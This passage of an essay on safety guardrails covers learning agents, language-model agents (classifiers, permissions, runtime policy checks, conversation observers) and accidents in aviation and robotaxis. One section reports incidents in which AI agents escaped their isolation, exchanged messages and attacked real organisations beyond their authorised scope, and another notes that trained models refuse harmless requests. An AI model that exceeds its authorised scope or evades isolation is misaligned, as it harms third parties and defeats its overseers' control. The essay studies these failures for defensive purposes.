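The objection that the agent comes to depend on the shield is stronger. Suppose a shield corrects the robot's choices at B, turning every "south" into "east", and the agent credits the resulting reward to the action it chose. It then learns to value south and east equally, so if someone removes the shield, the robot may well go south into the wet cell. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a shield which corrects choices has to stay in place after training. Penalising the agent for choices the shield corrects teaches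 it to avoid them, but does not guarantee that the final policy never makes them.

Masking does not solve the problem either. An agent that has never been able to go south at B has learned nothing about doing so. If its software starts every action at a value of 0 and each step carries a one-point penalty, the untried action will have a higher value than the ones it has tried, and the agent will take it as soon as the mask is removed.

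Penalties seem to reduce the dependence. In the quadrotor experiments, penalised agents needed the fewest interventions and earned the most reward. But penalties can also distort what the agent learns. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, the shielded agents that Alshiekh and colleagues penalised settled on a longer route than necessary. Only an unpenalised agent that could submit three ranked choices at each step found the best route.

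A low rate of intervention is also only indirect evidence that an agent can behave safely without its shield. An agent that needs correction once in 10,000 steps may still have a fatal accident on that step if the shield is off. The direct test is to train the agent with the shield, then switch the shield off in a simulator and count the violations. Neither study includes this test in its main results. Until engineers have run it on a system, they should assume that the system needs its shield in service and maintain the shield as a safety-critical part.

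## Enforcing the boundary on language-model agents

A shield can protect a learning robot because engineers can describe a grid or a water tank in a model small enough to search. Nobody has such a model for an agent built on a language model. Its state consists of everything the user and the agent have written, the files and web pages the agent has opened, and whatever its earlier actions have changed. Its actions are text and tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to send an e-mail, query a database or make a payment. Some limits on these actions are as definite as a speed limit, but others depend on what words mean, and reasonable people may disagree about where they lie.

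Suppose a small firm uses an agent to buy office supplies. The agent may spend up to £500 on one order and £2,000 in a month, must use approved suppliers, and should buy only what the office needs. A computer can check the spending limits by arithmetic and the supplier against a list, but the last rule requires a judgement about what counts as a need. The firm and its software vendors can enforce these rules at five points: the agent's instructions, the model's training, classifiers that read its input and output, permissions on its tools, and a policy that checks each action before it happens.

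### Instructions and training

The easiest option is to write the limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. This makes an order for £620 less likely, but if the model proposes one anyway, the prompt cannot stop the payment. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (Alglave, 2026), an opinion column by a computer scientist at Arm and University College London, gives two reasons for not relying on prompts alone. Language models can ignore their instructions, and they do not seem to separate instructions clearly from the other text they read, such as a supplier's web page.

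Language models can also follow instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) told GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2 to be a friendly companion making casual small talk. Three volunteers held 50 conversations with each model, and raters scored the responses on five-point scales. With each successive response, the models became about 0.1 points wordier, 0.11 points more specific and 0.1 points less coherent. Over ten responses, that adds up to about one point on each scale. These models have long been superseded, so current ones may drift less.

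Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and developers train it on the results. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write that both methods have brought substantial gains but that the assurances they provide are statistical. The training examples cover only a small sample of possible conversations, and models trained this way often refuse harmless requests.

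In the York researchers' terms, training is an intrinsic control. It might make the purchasing agent unwilling to deceive a supplier, but it cannot teach the agent the firm's £500 limit, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know the firm's rules. Training also influences choices that later checks cannot easily judge, such as which of two chairs better suits the person who asked.

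### Classifiers on input and output

A classifier in this setting is a separate model that checks whether text belongs to a forbidden category, such as incitement to self-harm. The surrounding system can then block the text or flag it. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model, but it detects only the categories they defined. They also have to choose a threshold, and a stricter one stops more violations but blocks more acceptable text.

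*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained classifiers to block forbidden content and measured their effect on ordinary use. The company listed permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples of each, and used them to train one classifier for input and another for output. In a test of 10,000 machine-written prompts seeking forbidden help, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the computation required rose by 23.7 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on live traffic.

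Even at rates this low, most interventions can be false activations, because forbidden requests are rare. Suppose 100 in every million requests are forbidden and a classifier stops 95 of them. If it also refuses 0.05 per cent of the harmless requests, it blocks about 500 of them, or about five for every forbidden request it stops. At 0.38 per cent it would block about 3,800. The acceptable number of false refusals depends on the harm. Blocking this many may well be justified for weapons, where one successful request could be disastrous, but probably not for mild rudeness.

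An output classifier could block an abusive e-mail from the purchasing agent to a supplier. It would probably pass the £620 order, because the text of a desk order is harmless whatever the price. A developer could give the classifier the £500 spending limit, but a line of code that compares the two numbers would be more reliable. Classifiers are most useful for limits that depend on the meaning of the text, which a line of code can't check.

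### Permissions on tools

The firm can enforce its limit on single orders by giving the agent a payment card that declines anything over £500. The bank applies this hard limit without reading the conversation, so it holds even if the agent misreads a price, forgets its instructions or follows someone else's. The firm can also use permissions to withhold a tool, so that an agent with no access to the payroll database cannot leak its contents, however badly the model behaves.

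Permissions become harder to manage when an agent can pass work to other agents. If the purchasing agent starts five helpers and each inherits a £500 card, the group can spend £2,500, although nobody approved that sum. Alglave calls for delegation limits that stop permissions from widening silently. She distinguishes bounded agents, whose tools, information and stopping conditions are fixed in advance and whose helpers cannot take on new roles, from governable adaptive agents, which may acquire new tools and roles while they work if they stay within explicit governance rules. It seems hard to her to control even a bounded agent with present technology, and harder still to control an adaptive one. A bounded agent should be enough for buying stationery.

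A permission also applies regardless of circumstances. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent permitted to issue refunds up to a set amount. Standard access control can confirm that a refund is within that limit, but not whether it needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the company has suspended refunds at the time.

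### Policies that check each action

A runtime policy fills this gap by checking each tool call after the model proposes it and before any software runs it. It is a safety filter, like those on aircraft and robots, but it usually holds or refuses an action instead of calculating the nearest safe one.

*AgentSpec* (2025) provides a small programming language for such policies. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to test, and what to do if the condition holds. The firm's monthly limit would take this form:

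- **Trigger:** the agent calls the payment tool.
- **Condition:** this order plus the month's earlier orders exceeds £2,000.
- **Enforcement:** hold the payment until a person confirms it.

A weaker enforcement option in *AgentSpec* has the agent re-examine its own decision, so the correction depends on the model that made the mistake. In tests, the rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that run code, all hazardous actions by agents that control robots, and all violations in automated driving, with delays measured in milliseconds. These are strong results for the hazards the rules were written to prevent, but they do not measure protection against other hazards or how many acceptable actions the rules blocked.

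Other systems generate the checks from written requirements. GuardAgent turns safety requirements into code that can reject or change an agent's planned actions. VeriGuard, which Miculicich and colleagues introduced in 2025, verifies the policy before deployment, and a monitor then compares each action with the verified version. Ramnauth and colleagues consider such systems stronger and easier to interpret than text filters, but point out that they need precise specifications and extra computing time. Verification can show that the code matches the specification, but the firm still has to decide whether the specification describes the behaviour it wants.

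AgentBound, the system that Kaul and colleagues propose, takes its limits from three sources. Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access and spend. A "behavioral constitution", signed by the agent's owner, covers when the agent should act, such as the amount above which it must ask first. A site action contract, which covers the website or service where the agent acts, states what the action will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Each source gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. The table applies this rule to four invented orders. The owner wants to review anything above £300, and the supplier's contract requires review of orders that nobody can cancel.

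| Proposed order | Authorisation | Owner's rules | Supplier's contract | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, £120 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Goes ahead |
| Chair, £340 | Permit | Review | Permit | Waits for a person |
| Printed cards, £90, no cancellation | Permit | Permit | Review | Waits for a person |
| Desk, £620 | Deny | Review | Permit | Refused |

A manager's approval satisfies the review for the chair, so the order goes ahead. The agent still cannot buy the desk, even if she approves it, because approval under one source does not lift a denial under another. Somebody has to change the authorisation itself first. This prevents a hurried approval from raising the spending limit unnoticed.

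AgentBound also issues a signed receipt for each decision, recording the exact versions of the delegation, rules and contract that applied. An auditor can later rerun the decision and confirm the result. The receipt proves that the system followed its rules, but not that the rules were sensible. Kaul and Lan work at eBay, where refunds and purchases by software agents are a practical concern, and their design suits actions that have a price and a recipient. It does not cover attacks on the model itself, including malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads. Such attacks could undermine some of the design's own rules. For example, an owner might require review when the agent's confidence is low, but the rule may not trigger if the confidence score comes from a model that someone has misled.

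Checking each action separately also fails to limit their combined effect. With only the £500 limit, the agent could place ten orders of £490 and spend £4,900. The monthly rule prevents this by keeping a running total, just as a counter let the delivery robot obey a limit on doorbell rings. Four orders of £490, totalling £1,960, would still pass even if they were all for chairs the office didn't need. Someone or something has to read the conversation to know what the office needs.

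### Bounding a whole conversation

Ramnauth and colleagues try to set limits on a conversation as a whole instead of on single replies. They work on robots that talk to people in homes and schools, where harm often builds up slowly. A tutoring program may give five blunt corrections in a row, each reasonable on its own, and leave a pupil unwilling to continue.

Language-model agents can be described with the same formal model as the delivery robot. The state is the conversation so far and everything else that affects what happens next, an action is a reply or a tool call, and the disturbance includes whatever the user does. In the ideal version, the guardrail masks every action that could take the conversation out of the zone. A conversation that starts in the zone then stays there, a property that control engineers call forward invariance.

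Nobody can specify exactly which conversations are acceptable or how a user will respond, so the Grounded Observer framework approximates both. One model proposes a reply, and a second component, the observer, measures features of the reply and the conversation and compares them with a set of rules. Each rule has a tolerance. For example, one rule in the paper requires a reply to score at least 0.50 for empathy when the user seems frustrated, and the tolerance determines how a reply that scores just below 0.50 is handled.

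| Empathy score of the reply | Shortfall | With a tolerance of 0.05 | With a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Goes out; the observer may advise the model to do better | The model must try again |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | The model must try again | The model must try again |

A tolerance near zero is close to a hard limit, while a wider one allows small lapses. Because the observer cannot examine every possible reply, it checks one at a time and has the model generate another if that one fails. If 30 per cent of replies fail and the failures are independent, a first attempt and three retries will all fail about 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). If all four attempts fail, the system needs a prepared reply that its designers already know is acceptable.

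The team has used versions of this design in three settings. The first was small talk. In their 2024 study, Ramnauth and colleagues used an observer to measure the length, tone, specificity and coherence of each reply from GPT-3.5. The model produced 250 replies in 50 text conversations with volunteers. The observer allowed 106 of them (42.4 per cent) but gave the model corrective advice for its next turn, and it made the model rewrite 14 (5.6 per cent). The replies were closer to the volunteers' style than those of the same model without an observer. Afterwards, 100 people watched videos of a robot using each version and rated the one with the observer between 1.0 and 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales for qualities such as naturalness.

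The ratings are better evidence than the comparison of style, which measured the same qualities that the observer was correcting. The boundary was also soft, since more than two-fifths of the replies reached the user with a fault that the observer had already detected. To keep the conversation moving, the system used a random factor to limit how often it forced a rewrite, so even a serious fault could get through. That is tolerable when the fault is a robot talking for too long, but not when an agent is making a payment. Most of the measurements concerned the current reply, so the system steadied the conversation mainly by correcting it repeatedly, without predicting where it was heading.

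In the second setting, a robot helped autistic adults practise small talk at home. The same team's *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small-Talk Training for ASD* (2025) describes a boundary on when the robot may speak. A camera counted the people in the room, and software judged whether any speech came from people present or from a television. The robot skipped the planned conversation if there were at least two people and the sound was not from a television or radio. A check on the robot's wording could not have replaced this boundary, because even a perfectly worded invitation to practise would have been unwelcome with a guest at dinner.

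Twenty-five adults held 2,114 conversations with the robot. On average, they started 34 per cent of the conversations in their first session and 64 per cent in their last. The rise is encouraging for the training but weak evidence for the guardrail, since every participant had the same system. Part of it may also have come from the robot waiting longer and longer for the person to speak before it started the conversation itself.

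The third setting was a school room where upset children go to calm down. For a month, a robot there offered activities such as guided breathing, drawing and small talk. Each activity had its own observer and rules, and a higher-level observer decided when to start, stop or change an activity. Ramnauth and colleagues found that the acceptable actions changed with the child's state. An open question suits a calm child but can make things worse for an overwhelmed one, for whom silence may be best. The robot sometimes had to interrupt a child who was stuck on one subject, which ordinary politeness would forbid.

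Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no absolute guarantee. An observer can enforce a rule only on features it can measure, and if it misreads a child's mood, the rule may fail without anyone noticing. They present the deployments as proof that such systems can be built and run, but accept that the deployments do not show that the observer outperforms other methods. They propose simulating a few turns ahead before approving a reply and tightening the rules gradually as a conversation nears a limit, which would bring the framework closer to the filters on aircraft and robots. Both additions would still depend on an estimate of what people are feeling.

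### What Rice's theorem does and does not rule out

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that guardrails which judge behaviour are bound to leave gaps. The expressiveness boundary encloses everything a system can do, and the governance boundary encloses everything its rules cover. The two rarely coincide, because different teams usually draw them at different times. Suppose the firm checks every call to the payment tool, but the agent can also e-mail a supplier and agree to a contract. The agent can then commit the firm's money without any check, which McCann would call an ungoverned capability. A rule about cryptocurrency payments would be "theater" because the agent cannot make them.

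This is a useful way to audit an agent, and it doesn't depend on a theorem. McCann also claims that mathematics prevents behavioural methods from closing the gap. He relies on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

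No checker can always tell whether a program will break a spending limit. For any program X, we can write a new one that runs X and, if X ever finishes, orders a desk for £620, which is over the limit. The new program breaks the limit exactly when X finishes. A checker that was always right about the limit could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

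Like the earlier result on perfect guards for language models, the theorem rules out only a checker that never errs in either direction. McCann acknowledges that an approximation may err in either direction. A checker that refuses every program it cannot prove safe lets no violation through, and its only errors are false activations. The theorem therefore does not make missed violations inevitable.

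The theorem is even less of an obstacle to checking an agent's next action. McCann writes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy, unless the monitor restricts which programs it handles. That holds if the monitor has to predict the action from the code. If the agent must declare the action first, the monitor only has to compare £620 with £500. McCann's own remedy relies on such declarations. Programs could compute freely but could act only by submitting structured requests, which a single checkpoint would approve or refuse. AgentBound places its checks at the same point, although it describes its approach as behavioural.

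McCann also notes, more briefly, that nobody can define "harmful" or "what the office needs" precisely enough for a program to test it without error. This is a more practical objection to classifiers than Rice's theorem, because it applies even to a single short e-mail.

His remedy leaves two problems open. The first is that permitted actions can together produce an unwanted result. McCann says that if two components are governed, so is their combination, but "governed" here means only that every action passed through the checkpoint. All four orders for unwanted chairs would pass it. Running totals can catch some combinations, as with the monthly limit. But deciding in general what a sequence of permitted actions will bring about means predicting the behaviour of the whole system, and Rice's theorem applies again. McCann also acknowledges that a system with a bad policy will faithfully carry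 it out.

The second problem is that the checkpoint must be the agent's only way to act. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems supporting his framework, which he sets out in a companion paper. Such proofs cover a mathematical description of a system, and an actual installation may have a network connection that the description leaves out. McCann is also affiliated with a company, Mashin, Inc., and may have a commercial interest in the architecture he recommends. This is a reason to want independent tests of any product based on that architecture, though it does not affect the logic of his argument.

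### Boundaries that someone stated and boundaries that something enforced

In several incidents in 2026, developers intended limits for their agents that their computer systems did not fully enforce. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

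In a later test, the UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Neither figure describes the product with its classifiers on, but a limit that relies on the model's own restraint cannot be treated as a hard one.

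In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Developers could in principle release such a model with stricter permissions and checks. That works for a purchasing agent with one card and a list of suppliers, because the firm can code most of its limits. But a general-purpose agent may have a web browser, a programming environment and access to a company's files, and a user may define its scope in one sentence, such as "fix the bug, but leave the customer records alone". Permissions can lock the records if the user knows where they all are. For anything the user has not thought to lock, the only limit is the instruction, which the agent has to understand and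 follow.

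## Deciding what happens at the edge

Whoever enforces a limit also has to decide what the system does on reaching it. It can warn, resist, block the action, slow down, stop, hand control to a person, or switch to a backup. Each response can be right in one situation and dangerous in another. In several well-documented accidents, people came to harm because of the response rather than where the limit was set.

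### How much time is left, and whether stopping is safe

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time for the person to respond and complete the manoeuvre. Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 m/s when its sensors detect a blocked lane 200 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 30² ÷ (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres, which leaves 87.5 metres, or 2.9 seconds, for someone to start braking. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds stops with 6.5 metres to spare. One who needs 6 seconds hits the obstacle at about 27 m/s. If the car brakes by itself after half a second, it stops more than 70 metres before the obstacle.

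Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot but impossible for an aeroplane in flight. A pump that supplies norepinephrine must not simply stop either, because a sudden fall in dose is dangerous. A car can stop, but in a motorway lane it becomes an obstacle. Engineers use the term "minimal-risk manoeuvre" for a fallback that brings a vehicle to the least dangerous condition it can reach, which might mean stopping in its lane, on the hard shoulder or at the next exit. For software agents, holding a payment rarely hurts anyone, but halting halfway through moving customer records may leave both copies incomplete.

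| Response | Conditions that favour it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | There is time to react, and the person may know something the machine does not | Nobody is paying attention |
| Resist | A person is at the controls, and crossing is occasionally right | A frightened person pushes through for no good reason |
| Block | Crossing is almost never right, and the machine can measure the boundary reliably | The measurement is false and nobody can overrule it |
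| Slow down | The danger grows with speed, and the situation is unclear | Faster traffic is close behind |
| Stop | Standing still harms nobody | The place is dangerous, or someone depends on the machine |
| Hand over | There is plenty of time and the person is ready | The person does not know what is happening |
| Switch to a backup | There is no time for a person | The backup acts on the same false data |

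### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

Airliner designers have argued for decades about whether an aircraft should block a pilot's attempt to leave its flight envelope or only resist it. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft stays controllable and intact. According to Airbus (2023), envelope protection should give pilots the best performance and control authority while minimising the risk that they lose control or overstress the aircraft. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, so they can provide this protection.

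Airbus chose hard limits, while Boeing chose soft ones. In normal operation, an Airbus pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets at most 2.5 g or the greatest angle of attack the computers allow. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air; if it is too large, the wing stalls.) Aviation Today (1999) describes how Boeing's aircraft sound and display warnings near a threshold and make the controls heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed 2.5 g and even reach 5 g.

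The standard argument for soft limits involves a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the Air Line Pilots Association, conceded that more than 3.8 g might damage the structure, but added that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". He is right up to a point. Over three seconds, a steady 2.5 g pull raises a level flight path by about 66 metres, and a 3.8 g pull raises it by about 124. Certification rules require airliners to withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g, one and a half times that load, without breaking. A pull between those two limits might therefore cause lasting damage to the aircraft but save everyone aboard.

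But the extra load is available only at high speed. For a given flap setting, the most a wing can produce before it stalls is roughly:

maximum load in g = (speed ÷ stalling speed)²

An aircraft must fly at 1.58 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g and at 1.95 times to reach 3.8 g. At 1.3 times, a typical approach speed, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, so a 2.5 g limit has no effect. The pilot's main danger at that speed is pulling back too far and stalling, and a hard limit on angle of attack lets her pull fully back at once without judging how far is too far. The case for soft limits on load therefore holds, but in fewer situations than the mountain example suggests.

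Rogers (1999) argues in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* that designers who prevent an override assume they have thought of every contingency, and that in trying to remove pilot error they may only replace it with design error. His example is an A320 that landed in Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft kept its braking devices locked until it sensed weight on both main wheels, so that pilots could not deploy them in the air. On a wet runway the aircraft skimmed over the water without enough weight on its wheels, so reverse thrust stayed locked. By the time the devices became available, too little runway remained. The system's boundary between "in the air" and "on the ground" was wrong for those conditions, and the pilots could not override it. The modified system extends the speed brakes slightly when one wheel senses weight, which presses the aircraft down, but it still had no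 manual override when Rogers was writing.

Soft limits have a different weakness. They leave the crew free to decide, but a crew that does not notice its speed falling will not know to correct it. In July 2013 a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow, and hit the ground short of the runway. Engineers later tested an automatic go-around system in a simulator. The system estimates how much height the aircraft would lose in the manoeuvre and starts it before the aircraft is too low to recover. In the simulator, it protected the aircraft even in extremely unsafe landing attempts.

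None of this shows that one manufacturer's philosophy is safer overall. The two accidents involved different faults, and we cannot infer from either how the other company's aircraft would have behaved. Rogers accepts that protection systems have tended to improve accident rates. He wanted full protection in ordinary flight, with a simple way for pilots to disengage it in an emergency.

The throttles of the McDonnell Douglas MD-90 had a limit that pilots could override. Airlines could order the engines rated at 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust, although they could produce over 30,000. A pilot who pushed the levers through a bar got the full amount, still with protection against overspeeding. This is hard to do by accident, but a pilot about to fly into a hillside can do it instantly. The bar is probably the closest cockpit equivalent of Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's climbable rail. Resistance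 can also supplement a hard limit. In experiments, control sticks that stiffen and vibrate near the edge of the flight envelope have improved pilots' performance without adding to their workload.

### Überlingen: two sound instructions that did not fit together

A person has good reason to cross a guardrail only if they know something it doesn't account for. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals between two aircraft to coordinate which should climb and which should descend. At that height, it issues a traffic warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach and, at about 35 seconds, an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out themselves.

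The account of the last minute in FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* allows a reconstruction almost second by second.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Swiss air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
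| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) had issued a command to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

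Either instruction alone would have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) also concluded that the controller's order to descend came too late to maintain the prescribed distance but would still have averted a collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS's boundary was sensibly placed, and it read the positions of the aircraft correctly. Its fallback was harmful only because it conflicted with the controller's and nobody had settled which took priority.

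The rules were contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection, while the freighter's crew had learned to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with the design of TCAS, since a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS does. A pilot who departs from the TCAS instruction also defeats the other aircraft's manoeuvre, which depends on her own.

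This is a hard case for the idea that people should be able to cross a guardrail, but Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger do not conclude from it that people should simply obey machines. The investigators recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot told to climb may therefore decline if climbing would be dangerous, but she may not descend. When two decision-makers rely on each other, it makes sense to let each do less than instructed but forbid the one action that would defeat the other's attempt to avoid a collision.

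Before Überlingen, a near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had exposed the danger of pilots disobeying TCAS. A jumbo jet followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing it to climb, and the other aircraft descended as TCAS instructed. Nine people were seriously injured in the last-second dive that prevented a collision. The Japanese recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) came a few weeks after Überlingen. ICAO strengthened the rules on following TCAS instructions from November 2003, which makes disobedience less likely. In 2008, a new version of TCAS allowed the system to reverse its instructions in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. The software therefore works better when a pilot does disobey.

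### Qantas Flight 72: a correct response to a false reading

Six years later, a hard limit caused the danger. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems on the aircraft. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* reports that the crew received false warnings of both stalling and flying too fast. Two minutes after the spikes began, the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

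The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The aircraft pitched down again, less violently, 2 minutes and 41 seconds later. The crew diverted to an airfield at Learmonth and landed.

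The computers had three independent readings of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of these strayed far from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with single spikes well, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could make the computers accept a false value. They then responded as if the wing were close to stalling. Taking the middle reading is one simple way to resist such a fault. With readings of 50, 2 and 2 degrees, the middle one is 2, whereas the average of the first two is 26.

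The error was in the system's reading of the aircraft's state. The limit on angle of attack was reasonable, and lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall. Having three units should have protected against a fault in one, but the software combined their data in a way that let the fault through. A pilot override would have been little use against the first pitch-down, because nobody can recognise a false command and cancel it in under two seconds. The crew would have had time to isolate the faulty unit before the second pitch-down if they had known what to do.

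Airbus first issued procedures for pilots to follow if the fault recurred, then redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit cannot affect the result, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011). The manufacturer of the data unit also committed to improving the unit's self-test. The investigators found only one such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours, which was within the limit that certification rules set for a hazard of this severity. The design therefore met its safety requirement even though it contained an error that years of reviews, simulations and tests had missed.

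### The Cruise robotaxi: a fallback that assumed the wrong collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

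The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the taxi's software had classified the crash as a side impact. The designers intended the car to pull over and clear the lane after a side impact. The software had also stopped tracking the woman, so its model of the surroundings did not include a person under the car. As with the Qantas aircraft, the system's estimate of its state was wrong. But the fallback is more to blame in this case, because it required the car to move after a collision even when the software could not reliably identify what the car had hit.

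Pulling over is not a foolish default. San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped and blocked its engines. The two errors are very unequal, though. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. If *p* is the probability that someone is under the car, staying put is better whenever:

1,000 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This holds for any *p* above about 0.1 per cent. A car that has just hit something would need very strong evidence that nobody is underneath before moving. If it lacks that evidence, it should wait and ask a remote operator or the emergency services to check.

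California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the collision response so that a car would stay still in similar cases. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The recall corrected this fallback, but the wider lesson is that the order of checks matters, because the software classified the type of collision first and took little account of where the victim was.

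### Handing control to a person

When a machine cannot find a safe fallback, designers usually rely on a human to take over as a last resort. How long this takes depends on what counts as taking over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.72 seconds. Averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the single figure is a poor basis for design. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent.

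These times measure how long people take to start acting, but acting well takes longer. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. Much of this research comes from simulators, where nobody can be hurt and participants usually expect something to happen. Drivers on a dull journey may well be slower.

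A designer should allow for slow drivers and have a plan for those who never respond. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and brakes at no more than 4 m/s² unless there is an emergency. At 30 m/s, ten seconds of driving and a stop at that rate take 412.5 metres. The car can allow that distance before a motorway exit it knows about from its map, but it has to deal with a lane blocked 200 metres ahead by itself.

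Monitoring is harder still, because the person has to notice the problem without being prompted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which requires constant supervision. They received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and with practice they became better at avoiding stronger warnings. Reminders that drivers can dismiss with a nudge may train them to nudge the wheel without getting them to watch the road. The sample was small, but the result fits what happens in other monitoring jobs.

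Professionals who monitor systems have the same difficulty. The controller responsible for the two aircraft that collided near Überlingen was working alone while a colleague rested, and was watching two screens while handling a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled a display that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know this, and his equipment did not indicate it. The BFU noted that on a quiet night shift a controller was more likely to lose track of the situation from having too little to do than from having too much.

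### Blame without control

The objection to human fallback is that it can protect the company better than the public. A person who has seconds to correct a machine, with little information and no practice, may have no real control over the outcome, yet the blame falls on her. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

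In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path, and Uber relied on the safety driver to brake. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had given one person hours of monitoring work, during which attention predictably lapses, and had made her the only safeguard against a fault it knew its software might have.

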